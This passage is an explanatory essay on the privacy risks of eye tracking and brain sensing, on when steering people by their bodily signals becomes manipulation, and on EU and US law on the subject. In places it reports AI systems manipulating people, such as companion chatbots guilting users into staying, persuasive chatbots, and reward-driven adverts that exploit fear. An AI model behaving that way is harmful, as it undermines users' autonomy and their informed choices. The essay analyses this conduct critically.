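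Sexual interest raises a different problem, because the person may already know about it and have good reason to hide it. Someone might accept eye tracking to play a racing game without realising that their pupils could react to the other players' avatars. Heller worries that companies will add predictions of sexual orientation to users' commercial profiles. Even a rough prediction could be dangerous for someone with a hostile family or government.

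Privacy policies do little to help users understand exactly what they are agreeing to, even if they read every word. Magee and colleagues reviewed the policies of 17 brands of brain-computer interfaces, headsets and fitness wearables. All the brain-computer interface and fitness companies collected cognitive biometric data in at least some circumstances. Five of the six headset makers either did so or had policies vague enough to allow it. The stated purposes were often broad, such as "providing the Services" or, at HTC, "to understand you and your preferences". Meta, Microsoft and WHOOP promised not to sell personal data but reserved the right to use it to target adverts.

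Refusing eye tracking is also difficult, because some headsets use it to save computing power by drawing fine detail only where the user is looking. A user who turns it off loses that feature. However, the headset needs each reading only for an instant, so a company could ask separately for permission to store or study gaze data. *Privacy Implications of Eye Tracking in Mixed Reality* (2020) goes further, proposing that companies use gaze data only for necessary purposes and never sell it or use it for advertising.

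Many users might well refuse if a company asked them separately. *Towards Everyday Virtual Reality through Eye Tracking* cites a survey in which people agreed to share their eye-tracking data only for research or when a government health agency co-owned it. Magee and colleagues recommend asking for explicit consent before processing such data and letting people change their answers at any time.

Consent works better for Ienca's narrow kind of mental privacy, where someone can agree to a particular reading for a particular purpose. For the broad kind, nobody can list in advance everything that future software might infer from old recordings. Ienca therefore recommends limiting what companies may use the data for, and checking that each inference is necessary and proportionate.

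### People who never agreed

Children can't judge these risks, so a parent usually decides for them. A parent who hands over a headset for a game probably isn't thinking about medical screening. Yet Heller cites research that found signs of autism in some young children's eye movements. The child may live for decades with a record they had no chance to refuse.

Bystanders may not even know that a sensor is present. Mecacci and Haselager suggest asking whether someone could use a given method of reading minds secretly, and whether they could use it against a person's will. EEG is hard to use in either way on a stranger, because it needs sensors on the head. An unwilling wearer can also ruin the recording by moving their muscles or thinking about something else. It is easier to abuse EEG by collecting extra information from people who willingly put on a headset, for instance to play a game.

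Cameras are much easier than brain sensors to use on strangers. Heller mentions software that assesses people's emotions from video of how they walk, and the London coffee posters read the faces of passers-by. A right that protected only brain data would not cover either case, so bystanders have more to gain from the wider definition that Magee and colleagues propose.

### The accuracy dilemma

Sensing can harm people whether or not it works well, because companies misjudge people when their inferences are poor and expose them when their inferences are good. Chandler argues similarly that brain data can threaten mental privacy whether it supports sound inferences or leads someone to base decisions on unsound ones.

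The same system can expose some people and misrepresent others. Suppose a company's software screens 10,000 headset users for an illness that 100 of them have. It correctly flags 80 of those 100, and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 9,900, or 495 people. If the company passes the results to an insurer, it exposes the illness of 80 people and misrepresents 495 others as ill. An improved version might flag 95 of the people who are ill and only 1 per cent of the rest, or 99 people. It would misrepresent far fewer people but expose 15 more.

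The accuracy needed depends on what someone will do with the result. A wrong guess about Marta and the repair stand means she sees an irrelevant advert. Mecacci and Haselager discuss an fMRI experiment that tested for paedophilic interest and classified 95 per cent of participants correctly, with no false positives. They think such a method could help to monitor therapy but might be too unreliable for a criminal court. The experiment included only people who cooperated, and the paedophiles among them had already admitted their interest.

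People who are misjudged may find it hard to correct the mistake. Chandler asks whether it is fair to treat an inference from brain data as more authoritative than what people say about their own experience. A company that trusts its sensor over Marta leaves her no way to object. If it listens, she may have to give up some privacy to be believed, for example by disclosing a heart condition to show that her racing heart was a symptom and not excitement.

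The dilemma is less serious when people ask for the inference and receive the result themselves. An accurate warning about a user's health then reveals nothing to anyone else, although a false one could still frighten the user.

### Keeping the data on the device

Magee and colleagues recommend processing raw bodily data on the user's own device by default, or encrypting it so that the company can't read it. They report that Apple's Vision Pro collects eye-tracking data only on what users select, not on everything they look at. Magic Leap was the only headset maker they reviewed that explicitly guaranteed on-device processing by default and promised never to collect biometric information.

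This reduces exposure, because a company can't sell, leak or reanalyse recordings it doesn't have. But the headset could analyse Marta's glances itself and send only the label "wants a repair stand", so the company would learn what it wanted to know without the raw data leaving her device. Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People's Privacy?* reports that Ienca and Farahany have a similar worry about laws that protect raw neural data but not the inferences companies draw by combining it with other information.

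Denying an app eye-tracking data may not stop it from learning where the user is looking. *EyeSpy* (2026) describes how software could infer gaze from the technique that draws fine detail only where the user looks.

Deleting data limits how it can be used later. In 2023, the headset maker Emotiv had to delete the brain data it held on a former senator because of a Chilean law. But deleting a recording doesn't take back inferences a company has already shared, or remove what a model has learned from the recording. Removing names protects people even less, because someone may be able to identify them by combining the data with other records. Nine of the companies that Magee and colleagues reviewed said they shared de-identified or aggregate data with third parties.

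None of these measures makes an inference more accurate. A headset that wrongly labels Marta as depressed is just as wrong if the calculation happens on her device. Deleting the recording can make the mistake harder to challenge, since the recording might have been her best evidence that the label was false.

### When people want to be read

Some of the most valuable uses of body-reading depend on signals that people can't deliberately produce or report. Ienca and Andorno describe a project by NASA and Jaguar to measure drivers' brainwaves and shake the steering wheel or pedals when their concentration lapses. Chandler points out that drowsy people may not realise they are drowsy, so an alarm that relied on their own reports could miss the danger. Better ways to detect pain could help patients who can't describe it.

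Brain-computer interfaces can also restore speech to people who have lost it, and selecting things by gaze could help people who can't use their hands. In the UOC interview, Bublitz treats access to assistive neurotechnology as a human rights issue in itself. He warns that excessive regulation could hold back treatments when nearly half of all people will develop a brain disorder.

Research on speech devices suggests a way to separate welcome sensing from unwelcome sensing. Ienca discusses a proposal by Narayan Sankaran and Winston Chiong to ask whether a signal reflects an intention to communicate. Brain activity that controls the speech muscles is closely tied to an attempt to speak. Activity that represents meaning occurs whether or not the person wants to say anything, so decoding it threatens privacy more. By the same test, Marta communicates when she looks at a button to select it,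 but not when her eyes wander to a repair stand. A headset could respond to the first look and discard the second.

Accepting sensing for one purpose does not mean accepting it for every purpose. Ienca notes that a speech device could also reveal the progress of a brain disease without decoding any sentences, which a patient who only wanted to talk may never have agreed to. A drowsiness alarm needs only the driver's recent signals, and the driver benefits from the warning. If the carmaker kept the recordings and sold them to an insurer, the driver could pay more for insurance as a result.

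## When does steering by bodily signals become manipulation?

A drowsiness alarm reads a driver's brainwaves and shakes the steering wheel, and few people would call that manipulation. Now suppose Marta's headset measures her skin conductance during an advert for a bicycle lock. The reading stays flat during the opening scene in a bright shop, then rises when a man saws through a chain at night. The software darkens the street, adds footsteps and keeps every change that raises the reading further, until Marta buys the lock. Video generators are still too slow for this, but a company could prepare the scenes in advance. Both systems sense a reaction and act on it, so the feedback loop alone can't explain why the advert seems worse.

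### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it. Persuasion and threats don't meet this definition, because people usually know when someone is giving them reasons or threatening them. An advert with a doctor's contact details on a health website doesn't meet it either. But if the doctor is a psychiatrist, and the advertiser targets people it suspects are depressed at the times of day when they feel worst, Susser and colleagues would call the advert manipulative.

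The lock advert fits this definition well. Marta knows that someone wants to sell her a lock, but not that the street got darker because of her reaction. She would struggle to find out, since she sees only one version. The software also learns what frightens her, and a frightened shopper may think less carefully about the price.

One difficulty is that some manipulation is obvious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure as examples. The companion chatbot's plea that it existed solely for the user was just as open. Susser and colleagues reply that such tactics are usually failed attempts at hidden influence, because people who notice an influence can take it into account when they decide.

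But noticing manipulation may not be enough. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of warnings about manipulative chatbots, points out that users may recognise manipulation and still follow the chatbot's advice. It also warns that flagging manipulation in the interface could imply that it is safe to carry on. A caption telling Marta that the advert follows her skin conductance would make the influence open, but the footsteps might frighten her just as much.

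### Bypassing reason and causing mistakes

Other philosophers define manipulation as influence that bypasses reasoning. Taken literally, this covers little besides subliminal messages that, as people imagine them, make someone buy a drink without thinking. It would not cover Marta's case, because she does think about whether she needs a lock. A looser version counts any non-rational influence, but that would include dressing up for an interview and graphic warnings about smoking.

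An involuntary reaction can be a good response to the facts. A cyclist's heart races when a lorry swerves towards her, and she is right to be afraid. The looser version is still tempting because bodily steering targets reactions people can't control.

Robert Noggle's 1996 account deals with this better. He holds that there are standards for beliefs, desires and emotions, and that manipulating someone means trying to make theirs fall short. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. Suppose thieves steal one bicycle in 200 each year in Marta's town. An advert that gives this figure leaves her calm, while the night scene alarms her even though nothing in it is false. If the advertiser is trying to make her more afraid than the risk warrants, it is manipulating her. If thieves had taken three bicycles from her street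 that week, showing her the same scene might not be manipulation, even if her skin reading were the same. The sensor can't distinguish the two situations because it measures her arousal, not the local crime rate.

Noggle's newer "Mistake Account" (2025) also covers open pressure. On this account, manipulation is influence that works by causing a mistake, which can include acting against one's better judgement. A user who knows she should go to bed but gives in to the chatbot's plea has made that kind of mistake. Not everyone accepts that pressure works this way, since giving in to persistent nagging can be a sensible way to get some peace.

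### When nobody meant to manipulate

Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation requires intention, and Noggle's 1996 account requires an attempt. The software behind the lock advert may not intend or attempt anything in the ordinary sense, because it just tests variations and keeps the ones that work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways to handle such systems, including dropping the requirement of intention, denying that software manipulates anyone, and calling its influence "manipulation-like".

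Michael Klenk's more practical account defines manipulation as influencing people without caring whether the method shows them good reasons to think, feel or act as the influencer wants. Anyone who can read a system's objective can partly check for this indifference. If the reward for the lock advert includes skin conductance and sales but nothing about the risk of theft, the company has built the indifference into the system. The same was true of the reward model for persuasive chatbots, which predicted only how far opinions would move. Klenk's account is broad, though, and would also cover a catchy soap jingle, which gives nobody a reason to buy the soap.

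### Rosenberg's thermostat

The technologist Louis Rosenberg thinks the feedback loop itself is dangerous when its goal is persuasion. *The Manipulation Problem* (Rosenberg, 2023) describes a system that tries to influence someone, senses the reaction, adjusts its tactics and repeats the process. The system works like a thermostat, which measures a room's temperature and adjusts the heating to reach a target, except that a person takes the place of the room and a company or government sets the target. The sensors pick up the person's words, tone of voice, facial expressions and pupil size.

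Rosenberg fears that such systems will weaken people's epistemic agency, their control over their own beliefs. A system could also remember whether facts, emotional appeals or playing on insecurities worked best on each person. *AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026) applies the argument to AI glasses. In its example, a user in a coffeehouse starts a casual conversation that gradually turns towards what a third party wants the user to do or believe.

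The thermostat comparison holds only if the controller can measure what it is meant to change. No sensor measures belief, and bodily signals are weak evidence even of feelings. Rosenberg argues that AI will be far more perceptive than a human salesperson because it can detect tiny facial movements and changes in skin colour, but software may still misinterpret the movements it detects.

The strongest measured persuasion came from text chatbots, without any bodily sensing. They seem to have outperformed expert humans because they could write more, not because they were better at reading people. None of these experiments gave a chatbot access to faces or voices, so Rosenberg's prediction about bodily signals remains untested.

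Rosenberg's proposed remedy has changed over time. The 2023 paper calls for rules against "closing the loop" around people for persuasive purposes, for example by tracking their emotional reactions. An article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) also proposes stopping AI systems from using people's verbal reactions to persuade them. Taken literally, this proposal would prevent a charity's chatbot from answering a donor's doubts.

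Rosenberg (2026) would bar AI agents from using such a loop to talk people into anything they had not explicitly asked for help with. Even when people had asked, Rosenberg would permit it only for medical, health and educational uses, with the user opting in each time. Rosenberg would also prefer to outlaw conversational advertising entirely.

There is a case for acting before companies come to depend on steering people by their bodily signals, even without proof that it works. But a rule limited to bodily signals would not have covered any of the chatbots that proved so persuasive in experiments.

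### Hypernudges

Persuasive systems can also work without conversation, by changing the setting in which people choose. A nudge alters behaviour predictably without forbidding any options or significantly changing their costs, as when a cafeteria puts fruit in front of the cake. In *‘Hypernudge’*, the legal scholar Yeung (2016) argues that personal data make nudges much more powerful. Yeung compares a speed hump, which slows every vehicle, including ambulances, with a navigation app, which works out a new route whenever a driver ignores its advice.

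Yeung's hypernudge uses data to keep adapting to the person's behaviour and surroundings, sends data back to the designer for other uses, and adjusts to trends across the whole population. In Marta's case, the system would darken the street in front of her in response to her skin reading, add the reading to the company's records, and use it to help decide which scenes other people see.

Yeung doubts that privacy notices make this acceptable, because few people read them and agreeing to share data is different from agreeing to be deceived. Yeung imagines a cafeteria sign telling customers that the healthier food has been put at the front so that they are more likely to choose it. The sign removes the deception but may also weaken the nudge. A similar caption for Marta might say, "This street is getting darker because your skin reacted." If the advertiser would refuse to show it for fear of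 losing the sale, the advert probably depends on her not knowing why the street darkens.

Most drivers want a navigation app to respond to where they are, so the same mechanism can serve people well. Chomanski (2022) writes in *Mental Integrity in the Attention Economy* that there is little direct evidence on how well hypernudges work, and that ordinary nudges have generally achieved less in the real world than in laboratories.

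Yeung thinks liberal political theory has little to say against techniques that companies disclose and users accept, even if the techniques are meant to keep people online longer. Sætra and Mills disagree in *Psychological interference, liberty and technology*, arguing that it is arbitrary to recognise physical interference with liberty but ignore its psychological equivalents.

### A right over one's attention

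The philosopher Bartlomiej Chomanski derives a right to attention from the right to bodily integrity. He argues that if it is wrong to interfere significantly with someone's body without consent, it is wrong to interfere with their mind for the same reasons. Attention is central to perceiving, remembering and acting, so other people have a duty not to redirect it against someone's will. This duty also covers involuntary attention, as when a sudden noise makes someone look up.

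This right has limits. A garish headline is too trivial a distraction to violate it, though Chomanski doubts that anyone can say exactly when a distraction becomes significant. A basketball player gives up the right to shoot free throws undisturbed by a hostile crowd, and paramedics may distract a whole park with their sirens.

Aas's *In defence of mental integrity* answers two objections that Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby and Peter Ubel raise against the underlying right. They object that more familiar rights already cover the same wrongs, and that the right would demand too much because people influence one another's minds all the time. The second objection is a serious problem for a right to attention, since any conversation could violate that right unless someone can explain which interference counts.

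Chomanski takes no position on whether platforms routinely violate the right. In the platforms' defence, people generally choose to use these services and can often pay to avoid adverts. By one estimate that Chomanski cites, an average user values a year of Facebook at more than $4,500, while social media companies earn about $5 to $200 a year from each user.

In *Is the Attention Economy Noxious?*, Castro and Pham (2020) criticise the market for attention without relying on a right to attention. They argue that it harms individuals and society, weakens people's control over their choices, and exploits their dependence on its services. Their evidence of harm includes a rise in teenage depression that coincided with the spread of smartphones. That rise could have other causes, but they also cite a trial in which people who gave up Facebook for a week felt better. They acknowledge that social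 media may benefit older adults.

Castro and Pham's point about dependence matters more for steering by bodily signals. A listener can switch off talk radio, but many people need their phones for work and would miss weddings and parties if they left social media. Their continued use is therefore weak evidence of consent. Castro and Pham propose warnings like those on cigarettes, which would inform people but leave them just as dependent. If employers or friends came to expect people to wear headsets, refusing to have one's body measured could become as hard as giving up a phone or social media.

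### Film-makers and comedians

Defenders of bodily steering can point out that artists have long done something similar. Film-makers show unfinished films to test audiences and recut the scenes that fall flat. A comedian who drops a failing joke and draws out one that works follows all of Rosenberg's steps. Audiences pay for this because they want to laugh or cry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that playing on emotions in drama may not be wrong at all.

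These examples show that a loop that responds to feelings can be harmless, but not that it always is. The comedian and the audience both want the audience to laugh. If the comedian used their skill at reading the audience to find the loneliest person in the room and sell them a bad pension, the fact that the person had bought a ticket wouldn't justify it.

Audiences also have less control over what bodily signals reveal, since people can keep quiet at a comedy club but can't hold back a change in skin conductance. Viewers who understand this may still want a film that responds to their pulse, and a rule against all steering by bodily signals would deny them that.

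### Speed, scale and one-sided knowledge

Speed alone doesn't turn an acceptable influence into manipulation. Software adjusts faster than most people can, which leaves less time to notice what is happening, but a good comedian can also adjust within a second.

A small influence matters more when it reaches many people. Suppose the dark street persuades one extra viewer in 1,000 to buy a lock. A salesperson would never notice that effect, but across 50 million viewers it adds 50,000 sales. Yeung worries more about platforms than about speed humps partly because of this reach. Still, if a frightening advert is fair to one person, showing it to millions of others doesn't make it unfair to her.

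Scale also gives the company knowledge that no viewer has. An A/B test can show that adverts with dark streets sell more locks, but Marta, who sees one advert once, can't tell whether the darkness affected her. When a salesperson flatters her, she can see who is doing it and ask a friend whether the same thing happened to them. If the software makes a different film for each viewer, even asking a friend may not help.

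This one-sided knowledge is the best reason to see a difference in kind, because it can make an influence covert in Susser and colleagues' sense. But a company could avoid it by showing viewers their readings, explaining what the system changes in response, and letting them replay the standard version.

### Four cases

The table applies these ideas to four imagined products. Each entry describes a typical version, and changing one feature can change the verdict.

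| Product | Whose goal does it serve? | Does the user know? | Would they endorse it on reflection? | Can they leave? | Manipulation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meditation app that follows heart rate | the user's | yes | probably | yes | no |
| Horror game that follows fear | the player's | yes, in outline | usually | yes | no |
| Advert that changes with arousal | the advertiser's | no | doubtful | yes, but they don't know they have a reason to | usually |
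| Political video that changes with arousal | the campaign's | no | doubtful | yes, but they don't know they have a reason to | usually, and it can harm others |

Suppose the meditation app slows its music to lower the user's heart rate. She bought it to become calmer, the app explains how it works, and she can switch it off. It influences her body without much reasoning on her part, but she chose the goal and the method. Rosenberg's 2026 proposal would permit it as a health use if she opted in. Noggle's standard raises a small doubt, because calm is the wrong response to some situations, such as chest pain.

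The verdict on the meditation app would change if the company rewarded it for daily use. The app might then learn that users come back more often when a session leaves them slightly tense. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) describes a similar risk in therapy and rehabilitation, where a robot could avoid difficult but necessary exercises to keep a patient engaged. It argues that manipulation depends on whose interests an influence serves. The user would still endorse the meditation app she thought she had bought, but probably not one that secretly left her tense so that she would come back.

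In the horror game, monsters appear when the player's heart rate falls. His fear is misplaced by Noggle's standard, because nothing in the room can hurt him, but being frightened by imaginary monsters is the point of the game. He doesn't know when the next monster will appear, and telling him would spoil the game. He has agreed in advance to some kinds of deception, which Yeung, following the bioethicist David Wendler, calls second-order consent.

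The player's agreement covers only the purpose he had in mind. If the game timed an offer of a £5 torch for when he was most frightened, it would be using fear he had asked for to get money he had not meant to spend. He also has to be able to stop quickly, because a ten-second delay on the pause button would matter much more when he is frightened than in a chess game.

The lock advert fails mainly because Marta doesn't know that it responds to her body, and because the advertiser chose the goal. Wanting to make money isn't enough to condemn an advert, since every shop wants the same. A skip button doesn't solve the problem, because Marta can't skip the advert on account of sensing she doesn't know about.

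Suppose the company shows Marta both versions a week later, along with her readings. She might say that she had needed a lock for months and was glad of the push. That would endorse the purchase, but she could still object to how the company got her to make it. Her objection would matter to Susser and colleagues, because they think the harm lies in how someone decides as well as in the result. *Autonomy and online manipulation* argues in reply that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, and that any loss of autonomy needs testing. Marta's answer would be some evidence of whether she lost autonomy, though people are often good at justifying what they have already bought.

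If she had explicitly agreed to let the headset show her adverts that responded to her arousal, the influence would no longer be hidden, but it could still mislead her about the risk of theft. Consent therefore addresses the objection about secrecy more fully than it addresses Noggle's.

In the political video, a candidate for mayor promises more police, and the streets on screen get darker until the viewer's skin conductance rises. The same objections apply, but the consequences affect more people. Marta can return a lock, and if she doesn't, the wasted money is her own. A vote helps decide who governs everyone else, including people who never saw the video. Yeung raises a related worry about "digital gerrymandering", in which a platform secretly arranges what people see to influence how they vote. A viewer who consents to this kind of influence can't consent on behalf of other citizens.

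A speaker at a rally also watches the crowd and repeats the lines that stir it, but everyone there hears the same speech, reporters can quote it, and the other candidate can answer it. If a campaign video changes in response to each voter's bodily signals, the other candidate may never learn what voters saw, and so may be unable to answer it. Publishing every version would help, provided the campaign also disclosed what made the software choose between them.

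## What does the law forbid?

As of December 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States has a general ban on optimising media for attention or persuasion. Their laws forbid doing so with certain methods or in certain settings, or require notice or consent before a company uses certain data. To see where these laws apply, suppose a streaming service re-edits a film trailer while a viewer, Marta, watches it. Her headset measures her pupils, software treats wide pupils as a sign of excitement, and the service keeps choosing shots that widen them until she rents the film.

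### The EU's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act has banned some uses of AI since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) bans manipulation, but only when all four of these conditions hold:

1. A company sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't.
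4. This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament pushed to add manipulative and deceptive ones. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, explained all three in 2025 guidelines that don't bind the courts. Subliminal techniques work outside awareness, like an image flashed too briefly to notice. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information, as when a chatbot imitates a relative's voice. Manipulative techniques aim to control behaviour in a way that undermines free choice. One of the Commission's examples is a system that uses background sounds or images to make people anxious, much like the lock advert with its darkening street.

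The ban can apply even when nobody intends the manipulation, so the word "purposefully" is misleading. The Commission notes that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from reinforcement learning on human feedback. The ban is wider in this respect than philosophical definitions that require intention. It also covers influence that people notice but can't resist, so telling viewers about a technique doesn't automatically make it lawful.

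Regulators ask whether the technique is likely to impair the decisions of an average member of the group it targets. They don't have to prove that it has already changed anyone's behaviour. If the system tailors its influence so closely to individuals that an average makes little sense, they can consider a particular person instead.

The ban requires significant harm, which excludes most advertising. Harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and the Commission weighs its severity, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The Commission considers a music service that infers listeners' moods and recommends songs to match unlikely to cause significant harm, provided it doesn't recommend too many depressing ones. It does regard advertising as manipulative if a system secretly infers consumers' emotions and offers them more expensive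 products when they are most likely to buy. But the ban would apply to such a system only if the harm were significant, so it could cover one that sold people ruinous loans but almost certainly not one that sold them overpriced bicycle locks.

Small harms to many people don't add up to a significant harm under the ban. The Commission counts scale as a factor but says the effect on each individual must also be significant. An advert that sells 50,000 people a lock they didn't need would probably fall outside the ban, even if it cost them millions of euros in total.

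Article 5(1)(b) separately bans harmful systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. It doesn't require proof that the system impaired an informed decision, since people in these groups may already find it harder to resist. The Commission gives the example of a game that studies each child's behaviour and times unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. Loneliness doesn't count as a vulnerability under this clause because anyone can be lonely, though exploiting it may breach Article 5(1)(a).

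The law can forbid some companion chatbots and not others. The Commission sees no significant harm in one that is merely appealing and keeps people engaged, but it lists emotional dependence that leads to suicidal behaviour as a possible harm. A chatbot that pleads with a user not to leave may be manipulative without causing harm that serious.

A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Practices that fall outside both bans may still breach the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which forbids misleading and aggressive selling whether or not it causes significant harm.

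### Inferring emotions

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, which the Act defines broadly enough to include eye movements, heartbeats, EEG and typing rhythm. A call centre may not use voice analysis to monitor its employees' anger, but it may use it on customers. A university may track students' eyes during an online exam to detect cheating, but not to measure their anxiety. The Act treats fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion, so a drowsiness alarm for drivers falls outside the ban.

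The ban doesn't cover text, and the chatbots in the persuasion experiments used only text. Software that infers Marta's frustration from how she types is using biometric data, but software that infers it from the words she types is not.

Outside work and education, emotion recognition is legal but regulated. Under Article 50(3), which took effect in August 2026, anyone who uses such a system must tell the people exposed to it that it is operating. They don't have to explain how the content changes in response to what it detects. That may limit the rule's effect, since an AI label alone did not make Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot less persuasive.

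The Act also classes emotion recognition systems as high-risk. Their makers will have to manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. These duties were to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

The trailer service treats wide pupils as a sign of excitement, so it would probably fail if it argued that it doesn't infer emotions. The Commission says that merely noticing a smile is not emotion recognition, but that using such signs to identify an emotion is. Software can choose the shots that widen pupils without labelling anyone as excited, and the argument would be harder to rebut if the company had simply trained a model to use pupil readings to increase film rentals.

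### When pupil size becomes sensitive data

EU data protection law regulates the use of personal data rather than persuasion techniques. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis for using personal data, such as consent, and must tell people why it collects the data. People can also object to its use for direct marketing. A separate EU rule on electronic privacy generally requires consent before a company reads information from someone's device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the person asked for. A headset may need to track where Marta is looking to draw the picture properly, but it doesn't need her pupil size to play a trailer, so reading that would generally require her consent.

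Article 9 of the GDPR gives stronger protection to special categories of data, which include health, sexual orientation and biometric data used to identify someone uniquely. A company would usually need explicit consent to use these for marketing. The European Commission notes that the GDPR's definition of biometric data is narrower than the AI Act's, because only the GDPR requires a link to identification. Marta's pupil readings can therefore be biometric under the AI Act without being a special category under the GDPR.

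That changes if the company uses the readings to infer something sensitive. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data can belong to a special category when they reveal sensitive facts indirectly. If the service infers from Marta's pupils which actors she finds attractive, it may be processing data about her sexual orientation. Her protection therefore depends partly on what the company infers, which she can't easily check.

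The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, forbids platforms, even with consent, from using special-category data to profile people for targeted adverts and from showing children adverts based on profiling. A separate regulation on political adverts, which has applied in full since October 2025, allows online targeting with personal data only if the person supplied the data and explicitly agreed to that use. It also bans profiling with special-category data. A campaign video that secretly adapted to voters' skin conductance would break these rules even if it caused no measurable harm.

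### Addictive design

Spain's data protection and competition authorities, AEPD and CNMC, write in *Addictive Design and Digital Platforms* that infinite scrolling, constant notifications and persistent recommendations can encourage compulsive use. The Digital Services Act doesn't ban these features by name, but it requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services pose, including risks to mental health. In February 2026 the European Commission took the preliminary view that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised feed breached this duty. A preliminary finding carries no fine, and the company can respond to it.

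Two EU proposals from autumn 2026, the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act, would address addictive design directly, but neither is law yet. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) identifies them as the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

The Commission published its proposal for the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) sets out the main provisions:

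- Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The Digital Services Act has a similar rule, but only for online platforms.
- Article 12 would extend the existing limits on profiled adverts beyond platforms. It would ban targeting that uses special-category data, or that reaches someone the trader knows with reasonable certainty to be a child.
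- The Commission could fine companies up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover for infringements that are widespread across the EU.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, reports that people would also be able to turn off addictive features. A less conspicuous provision could matter as much. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, note that the text treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", confirming an existing reading of the current directive. A trick that kept someone scrolling for another hour could then be unfair even if they bought nothing.

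The trailer would be easier to challenge under the proposal than under the AI Act, because Article 10 of the proposal does not require significant harm. The ban on targeted adverts would help less, because pupil readings count as special-category data only if they identify Marta or reveal something like her health or sexual orientation. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a broader ban on personalised adverts that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog found no such ban in Article 12.

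### Neural data: UNESCO, Chile and the American states

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. In it, UNESCO asks governments to require explicit consent and transparency when companies collect brain data, warns against using the technology to monitor employees, and calls for better regulation of products that might influence behaviour or encourage addiction. The Recommendation also covers other data that can reveal mental states. It is not legally binding unless a country writes it into its own law.

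In 2021 Chile amended its constitution to protect brain activity and information drawn from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, bought an EEG headset from Emotiv and sued the company over the recordings it kept. Emotiv argued that Girardi had accepted its terms and that it had anonymised the data it used for research. In August 2023 the country's Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Girardi. It held that using the data for research required specific consent, ordered Emotiv to delete the recordings and told the authorities to examine the device. The case concerned the storage and reuse of brain data, so the court did not decide whether a company may use brain signals to steer what someone sees.

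The American states have mostly added neural data to existing privacy laws. Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* (2026) counted five such laws by July: in Colorado, California, Connecticut, Montana and Vermont. Delaware's legislature had passed a bill that the governor had not yet signed. Victory (2025), in *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem*, compared the definitions in the first four, which lead to different answers for the trailer service:

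| State | Which measurements count | Does that include pupil size? |
|---|---|---|
| California | activity of the brain, spinal cord or other nerves, but nothing inferred from non-neural information | unclear |
| Montana | similar, but not the physical effects of nerve activity | no, the law excludes pupil dilation by name |
| Connecticut | activity of the brain and spinal cord only | probably not |
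| Colorado | activity of the brain, spinal cord or other nerves, if a company uses it to identify people | not unless it helps to identify the viewer |

The states also impose different duties. Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026) reports that a company in Connecticut generally needs express consent to process neural data unless the processing is reasonably necessary, and needs consent to use the data for targeted advertising. Montana's consent rules are the most detailed, but Victory points out that they may apply only to companies that sell genetic tests or handle genetic data, because the legislature added them to a genetic privacy law. California gives neural data extra protection only when a company uses the data to infer something about the consumer.

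### American feeds and chatbots

Some American laws regulate the feedback loop, mainly to protect children. New York and California both passed laws in 2024 that forbid social media companies to give minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. Such a feed recommends other users' posts based on information about the user or their device, which would include a teenager's heart rate. New York's law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules, which were at the proposal stage in September 2025. That month a federal appeals court rejected most of a trade group's challenge to California's law. Neither law would stop the trailer service, because it shows its own trailers and not users' posts.

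California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires companies to make clear that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think it was human. They must also have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must remind minors every three hours to take a break. An earlier draft also restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, but legislators removed that part. The law doesn't ban a chatbot from making an adult feel guilty for saying goodbye. New York has a similar law, in force since November 2025.

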